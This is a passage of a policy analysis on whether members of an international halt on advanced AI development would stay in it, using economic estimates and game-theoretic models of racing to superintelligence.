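Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether and how soon machines will do nearly all human work. AI that could do this is close to the starting point for the last stretch to superintelligence, so a growth explosion would probably begin late in an outsider's project. It would also need many chips. By the estimates in *Part 1*, a current eight-chip server could replace over a hundred workers, or about 16 per chip. A covert project with 500,000 such chips could replace about eight million workers, or 16% of a workforce of 50 million, but would then have no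 chips left for research. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude, so a small stock of chips might replace many more workers. On the central estimate, however, replacing the whole workforce would take about three million chips.

Members' economies would also keep growing. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Furman expects US productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year and thinks people now use only a small part of what existing models can do. If a halt froze AI at today's level, members could still make use of the rest. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, predicts that even under a freeze, AI would bring a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years.

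Plan A would let members grow much faster than that. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output rises about 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. To prevent a race in growth, governments would limit the economy to one doubling a year through tradable permits for computing power, and would confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all sides could monitor. Over the decade, the output of a country that stayed out and grew 5% a year would shrink more than a hundredfold relative to the world's. If the plan's growth forecast is right, the economic pressure would fall mostly on outsiders.

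### Firms that lose business

Under the MIRI draft, firms outside the halt would have lower costs because they would not pay for monitoring or comply with limits on training. MIRI expects them to undercut firms in member states, and those firms would then lobby their governments against the agreement. Outside firms would press their own governments not to join, because they could make huge profits from more capable AI without paying for any catastrophe it caused. Seeing this, firms in countries still deciding whether to join would grow wary of the agreement.

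The price gap could widen quickly if members' research stopped. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimated, then after two years an outside firm could offer the same service with a ninth of the computing power a member's firm would need.

The loss would spread beyond AI companies, because a bank or engineering firm inside the halt would compete with foreign firms that used better AI. Forethought thinks much of the value from AI may go to businesses that combine it with factories, workers and expertise. Those businesses employ far more people than AI companies, so governments would find their complaints harder to ignore.

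Some of this pressure would begin as soon as the halt started, whatever countries outside it did. Americans spend about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment in them, and seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. In Furman's simulation, an end to the data centre boom and the loss of the AI stock gains would cut US growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. A halt that stopped new construction could cause a similar slowdown, and shareholders who lost money would have a reason to oppose it.

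Workers and other voters in member states might not envy an outsider that grew at 15% a year if its unemployment were also high. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030.

### Researchers and investors who move

Only a small number of people can advance leading AI, so an outsider would gain a great deal by attracting a few of them, and member states would lose those researchers' skills. The MIRI draft would make it illegal for citizens or firms of member states to fund, host, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to do it could face arrest. MIRI also suggests discouraging people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states, as the US government already does for staff of some scientific offices.

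MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to work on safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit. The cost looks small, since paying the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, or 0.6% of what Americans now spend on data centres. Some researchers would still leave because they wanted to build more powerful AI or rejected the case for a halt.

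Halting states would find it harder to keep investment at home. In the extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and capital owners' income would be about 80% higher than without AI. Part of that increase would be a return on extra capital, but owners would still have a strong incentive to invest where AI was advancing fastest. Under the MIRI draft, they could not fund banned research, but they might still be able to fund a robot factory or a power station that served an outsider's growing economy.

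### Import bans and access to computing

MIRI proposes that the coalition ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement to protect members' firms. The ban would work best against open sales to large firms and public bodies. It would do less to stop people from using a foreign service over the internet, and it would not cover goods, so an outside country could use better AI to design a cheaper car or medicine and export that.

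The ban would also deprive members' hospitals and engineers of better tools. This loss would grow as the outsider's AI improved, and so would the number of people inside the halt who wanted the ban lifted.

MIRI proposes that countries that join get technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and that richer members pay a share of the monitoring costs. The founders would do most of the expensive early monitoring, so a small country that joined later would pay less.

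This offer is most attractive at the beginning, when members have the best AI and nearly all the chips. If the halt level stayed fixed and an outsider's AI passed it, access to the members' older AI would be worth less. Forethought recommends that middle powers threaten to turn to China if the United States refuses them its leading AI. A member of the halt could likewise threaten to turn to any outsider selling better AI. If both superpowers joined, there would be no such supplier at first, but one could emerge later, which is a further reason for the coalition to bring in every country with a large stock of chips.

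### How far the comparison with climate clubs holds

Climate agreements face a similar problem, because a country that does not cut its emissions still benefits from others' cuts. In the model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015), the only coalitions that were stable without sanctions on non-members made minimal cuts, but small trade penalties on non-members were enough to make a large coalition stable.

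The result supports the general idea of making it more expensive to stay outside the halt, but it also suggests a broader penalty than MIRI's import ban. The Niskanen Center's *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* explains that Nordhaus preferred a uniform tariff on everything non-members sold to the club over duties based on the carbon in each product. With a uniform tariff, the coalition would not have to work out how much AI had gone into an imported car.

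A halt has one advantage over a climate club, because its members could withhold chips and chipmaking machines, which outsiders cannot easily replace. Forethought points out that no country can make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity, and describes a hypothetical in which a sudden end to trade cuts output to a third of its previous level.

But the penalties work in Nordhaus's model because staying out brings a limited gain. Suppose a tariff costs an outsider 2% of its output. If it grew at 4% while members grew at 3%, the extra growth would make up the loss in about two years, so the coalition would have to keep raising the tariff. If its output doubled every year, it would make up the loss in under two weeks. Even after an embargo that cut its output to a third, it would recover in 19 months, compared with almost eight years at 15% growth. Trade penalties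 could therefore keep states in a halt if growth were ordinary, but they would be weakest when outsiders were growing fastest, which is when members would have most to fear.

Another difference is that a climate club can succeed with some countries outside it, because each adds only part of the world's emissions, whereas a halt fails if a single outsider builds superintelligence. Even if 95% of the world joined a halt, it might achieve nothing if the remaining 5% included a state with millions of chips.

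Size would also protect a larger coalition less than it might appear. Forethought argues that if growth kept accelerating, a trading bloc with more than half of world output could outgrow everyone else, and that countries behind the leader could keep up by copying its technology. But members of a halt would have agreed not to copy the most important technology. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or maybe months, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

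### Whether economic gains would end a halt first

Military gains would probably come before economic ones. AI that finds software flaws or breaks encryption can help a government as soon as it exists, whereas growth depends on thousands of firms adopting AI and on new factories and power stations. If an outsider could automate all work after two years and build superintelligence after three, its energy production would first double in year six or seven. If full automation took six years and superintelligence ten, the first doubling would come in about year ten or eleven. In both cases superintelligence would arrive before most of the growth, or at about the same time.

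Rapid growth would also be hard to hide. Members would soon notice a country doubling its power supply. But early warning would help little against a nuclear-armed state that they could not stop, and its new wealth would add to the military threat.

Economic gains alone could end a halt in two circumstances. The first is a long freeze. If an outsider's economy grew at 5% a year and a member's at 3%, the member would lose its five points of influence in about ten years, and MIRI's agreement might last for decades. The second is that an outsider's progress towards superintelligence stalls but its economy grows at 15% a year without full automation, roughly as in the extreme scenario. Members could then lose five points in under two years, leaving trade penalties little time to work.

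## Whether members would keep the halt while in doubt

Members would have to decide whether to stay in the halt without knowing how many covert projects existed or how fast they were moving. Whether they kept the halt would depend partly on what they expected to happen to them if an outsider reached superintelligence first.

### Whether being overtaken is a reason to race

The case for the condition assumes that a member would be worse off being beaten to superintelligence than racing for it. Anyone certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, has to reject this assumption. A member with that belief would gain nothing by building it first and would have reason to act only to stop the outsider. The condition would still determine whether the halt was safe, but not whether members stayed in it.

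If the first builder of superintelligence could control it and win a lasting advantage, a member that could not stop the outsider would have to try to build it first.

Most governments would probably hold a view somewhere in between. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, models two states that can each build superintelligence or refrain. Winning is worth W, losing costs W, and a catastrophe costs D. If q is the chance that the winner loses control, a state that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD. It does better to refrain if

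**q > W / (W + D)**

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state gains by building while the other refrains only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Below that level, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each builds whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Above it, they are in a stag hunt, where each would rather refrain as long as the other does too.

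Under the same model, however, a state does better to race once an outsider is already building and cannot be stopped. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, and each can expect −qD. A state that stays out expects −(1 − q)W − qD, which is worse for any q below 100%. Even a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 90% would race, because staying out would not make the world any safer.

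That result depends on a second racer adding no danger. In practice, a second racer would leave both sides less time for safety. Suppose an even race is worth three times as much to a member as being overtaken, if people keep control. Racing is then the worse choice only if it cuts the chance of keeping control by more than two-thirds, for example from 80% to under 27%.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a state to pause while its rival raced, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that the winner takes everything. If the two states are equally capable and small differences in capability usually decide the race, a catastrophe would have to be about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. If luck matters more, it would have to be about twice as bad.

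But a state that pauses in this model still has an 18% chance of winning in the first case and 32% in the second, while a country that had really stopped would have almost no chance. If its chance were zero, racing would be better however bad the catastrophe, for the same reason as in the essay's model. So fear of superintelligence would keep a member from racing a successful outsider only if the member thought catastrophe nearly certain or believed its own racing would add a lot to the danger.

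### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a nuclear-armed state would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack it.

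The racing state could avoid an attack in three ways, none of them reassuring. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the racing state would have nobody to race. It might hide the project, which would be hard at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to make their system safe.

A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. Even if people kept control, the few who ran the system could overpower their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it trusted the others to do so.

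They illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. For a state that thinks there is a chance c that the other will hold back, the expected value of restraint is 10c and that of racing is 1 + c, so restraint is better whenever c is above one-ninth, about 11%. They infer that even far from perfect verification could support an agreement.

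However, the trust needed depends on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 and a mutual race 5, a state would need to be at least 83% confident that the other would hold back.

Another example shows why a state might race despite the danger. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would build, but it would hold back if a halt could bring the chance of a Chinese project succeeding below 10%. The argument therefore still needs a coalition that can usually respond in time.

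Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show when each state can still gain by defecting. Their two countries can develop AI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both bear a shared risk that costs c. Coming first is worth A and coming second B, and x is the chance that the slower country wins anyway. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

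**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

If the slower country has a 20% chance of winning, both countries accelerate unless the expected loss from the shared risk exceeds 30% of the difference in value between coming first and second. Even if the loss is larger, a mutual race remains stable, because the risk arises as soon as one country accelerates and the other can't remove it by stopping alone.

In a version with many rounds, countries also gain from each step before the final breakthrough. When the breakthrough is unlikely to come soon, these smaller gains matter most. Members that thought superintelligence was decades away might therefore break a halt for an ordinary commercial or military advantage.

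Fear of AI may also do more to lower the halt's limit than to stop cheating. Members that thought a certain kind of AI was dangerous would set the limit well below it, so the first step past the limit might be fairly safe and quite useful. Katzke and Futerman's argument is persuasive as a reason for a well-informed superpower not to race openly for superintelligence. It is weaker as a reason to avoid small violations, and for an outsider that does not believe in the danger.

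### A rule for staying or leaving

A member's choice can be reduced to three values. Let a lasting halt be worth 1, racing r, and staying in the halt but being overtaken o, with the risk of catastrophe already included in r and o. If p is the chance of being overtaken, staying is worth (1 − p) + po. The member should stay if

**p < (1 − r) / (1 − o)**

| What the member believes | Racing (r) | Being overtaken (o) | Leaves if the chance of being overtaken is above |
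|---|---|---|---|
| A race is dangerous and losing it would be bad | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% |
| A race is almost as good as a halt | 0.9 | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| A race is very dangerous | 0.3 | 0.2 | 87.5% |
| The winner would treat other countries fairly well | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it | 0 | 0 | Never leaves |

In the earlier detection example, the coalition had a 55% chance of finding a three-year project in time, so it would be overtaken 45% of the time. A member willing to accept a 50% chance of being overtaken would stay, and one willing to accept only 12.5% would leave. If there were only a one-in-four chance that any outsider would try, the chance of being overtaken would fall to 11% and both would stay. If the project needed ten years, the chance would be about 4% even if an outsider were certain to try.

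The value of racing has to include the chance of losing. Without a halt, outsiders also advance, and they can buy chips openly, use newly published methods and steal better models. Suppose winning a race is worth 1, the same as a lasting halt, and losing it is worth 0.2. A race is then worth 0.6 to a member with an even chance of winning and 0.9 to one with a seven-in-eight chance. Their limits of 50% and 12.5% equal their chances of losing, so under the rule, a member in this case should stay if it is less likely to be overtaken during the halt than in a race.

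Many worries about outsiders look less serious when a halt is compared with having no deal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China's covert project would reach superintelligence, if at all, at least 13 years later than it would have arrived without a deal. A country that refused the deal for fear of that project would risk losing the race much sooner.

The leading country has the most to give up by halting. If it preferred dominance to a halt, and valued winning at 1.2 and the halt at 1, a seven-in-eight chance of winning would make the race worth about 1.08. It would then race even if no outsider could overtake it. If the danger of losing control reduced the value of winning to 0.8, it would keep the halt unless it put the chance of an outsider overtaking it above 34%. Its government's view of the danger could therefore matter more than the quality of the coalition's intelligence.

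*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes the opposite, that a leader is easier to persuade than a laggard, because in the paper's model a leader that pauses keeps its advantage and still usually wins. That might be true of a short pause, but a long halt would give the other members time to catch up to the halt level.

The rule doesn't account for how long the halt lasts. If the chance of being overtaken were 1% a month, it would be about 11% over one year, 21% over two and 70% over ten. A member willing to accept at most a 12.5% chance of being overtaken would accept a halt of one year but not two.

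It also treats the decision as final, although a member that stays can still leave later. Suppose that in half the cases where an outsider breaks out, the member notices early enough to enter a late race worth 0.5. The limit would then rise from 50% to about 62%. Leaving is harder to undo than staying, because other members would probably resume development too. A member unsure of its estimates would therefore have some reason to wait for better evidence.

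### Doubts about other members

A member willing to keep the halt might still leave if it expected others to. Suppose two superpowers agree that there is a 15% chance of an outsider overtaking them, but one will tolerate a risk of up to 12.5% and the other up to 50%. The first leaves, and the second then has to race, although it was satisfied with the halt. If the second sees this coming, it may leave first. The halt's stability would therefore depend on the indispensable member with the lowest tolerance for risk, and on how much risk the others believed that member would tolerate.

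The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this kind of fear in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. As Abraham and colleagues summarise it, states that try to make themselves safer often threaten others unintentionally, especially when defensive and offensive preparations look alike. A member that kept data centres ready in case an outsider broke out would look much like a member preparing to break out itself.

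How much members need to trust each other depends on how much a head start is worth. Suppose, as before, that a halt is worth 1, a race 0.6 and being left behind 0.2. If resuming development alone were worth 0.8, a member should stay as long as it was at least 67% confident that the others would stay. If a head start were worth 0.95, it would need to be 89% confident. A coalition of middle powers might depend on several members. If a member relied on five others, each 95% likely to stay, the chance of all five staying would be 77%, which is enough in the first case but not in the second.

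In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how such doubts could prevent a halt from starting. In their model, two firms advance a dangerous technology. Each can stop for good, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, the firms may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. If the delay is shorter, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second.

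Trust matters as well as speed, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When it is high, two rational firms almost always stop. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster news can at first make things worse because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

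Their later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms resume development, as members of a halt could. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels both are stable, so the same two governments could end up racing or holding back, even with their interests unchanged. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that accumulating risks to human survival could create the conditions for cooperation.

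Members could reduce these doubts by agreeing in advance how to respond to warning signs. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that governments choose early signs, such as a rapid increase in AI's share of AI research, and slow specified work when they appear. The agreement would only need to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying made more sense. Katzke and Futerman expect trust to grow as states see each other keep the agreement. That trust would help a halt that had lasted through its first years, though a few years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that no state had a hidden project.

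### When information calms a race and when it inflames it

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in a 2016 model of a race to build AI that better intelligence about rivals does not always make competitors more careful. Each competitor has a certain capability and can go faster by giving up safety. The fastest wins, and the winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would harm everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* summarises the three cases they compared, in which competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

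When two bitter rivals know each other's capability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose complete safety reduces a developer's speed by 1 unit. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then maintain only 30% safety. If it tried to be safer, its rival could overtake it without cutting its own safety all the way to zero, and would rather take that risk than lose. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

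If each country's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, disaster follows about 42% of the time when both capabilities are public and 33% of the time when each country knows only its own. Knowing each other's capability reduces the risk when the countries are far apart, though a lead larger than 1 adds no further safety. But two countries that learn they are nearly level give up almost all of their safety.

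In that model the faster competitor always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the weaker state sometimes wins. Public information is then more dangerous than private information only if a small lead nearly always decides the race. Otherwise public information is safer on balance, because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

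American scientists working on the atomic bomb did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Accurate news that a rival is far behind can remove a reason to race. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* reports that learning it has fallen behind can give a country a reason to race, although an idealised experiment is weak evidence about governments.

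For a halt, this suggests that the coalition should share intelligence showing that outsiders have few chips or poor methods. Evidence that an outsider was close to superintelligence would be riskier to share, since it might push some members to leave, but the coalition could not organise a response without it. Members would be nearly level with each other, because the halt would hold them all to the same limit. If the halt collapsed, they would know that the race was close, which is the most dangerous case if small leads are decisive.

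The gap also affects whether members could persuade an outsider to hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard does not deploy a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader, if the laggard is fairly weak or the rivalry is only moderately hostile. A weak outsider might therefore need little persuading.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal for stronger laggards, in which the leader shares its older discoveries and the laggard gives up the race for the most powerful technology. Stafford and Trager compare this deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up the bomb. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

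Sharing knowledge can sustain a deal when payments would fail, because a leader that gets far enough ahead has no reason to go on paying, and the laggard knows this from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. The deal can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

When the stakes are high, however, the deal may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides keep the deal if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing.

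The leader in this model maintains the gap by continuing to advance. Members of a halt with a fixed limit would stop advancing, so an outsider that improved its methods would come closer each year until the deal was no longer worth keeping. Members could restore the gap only by raising the limit.
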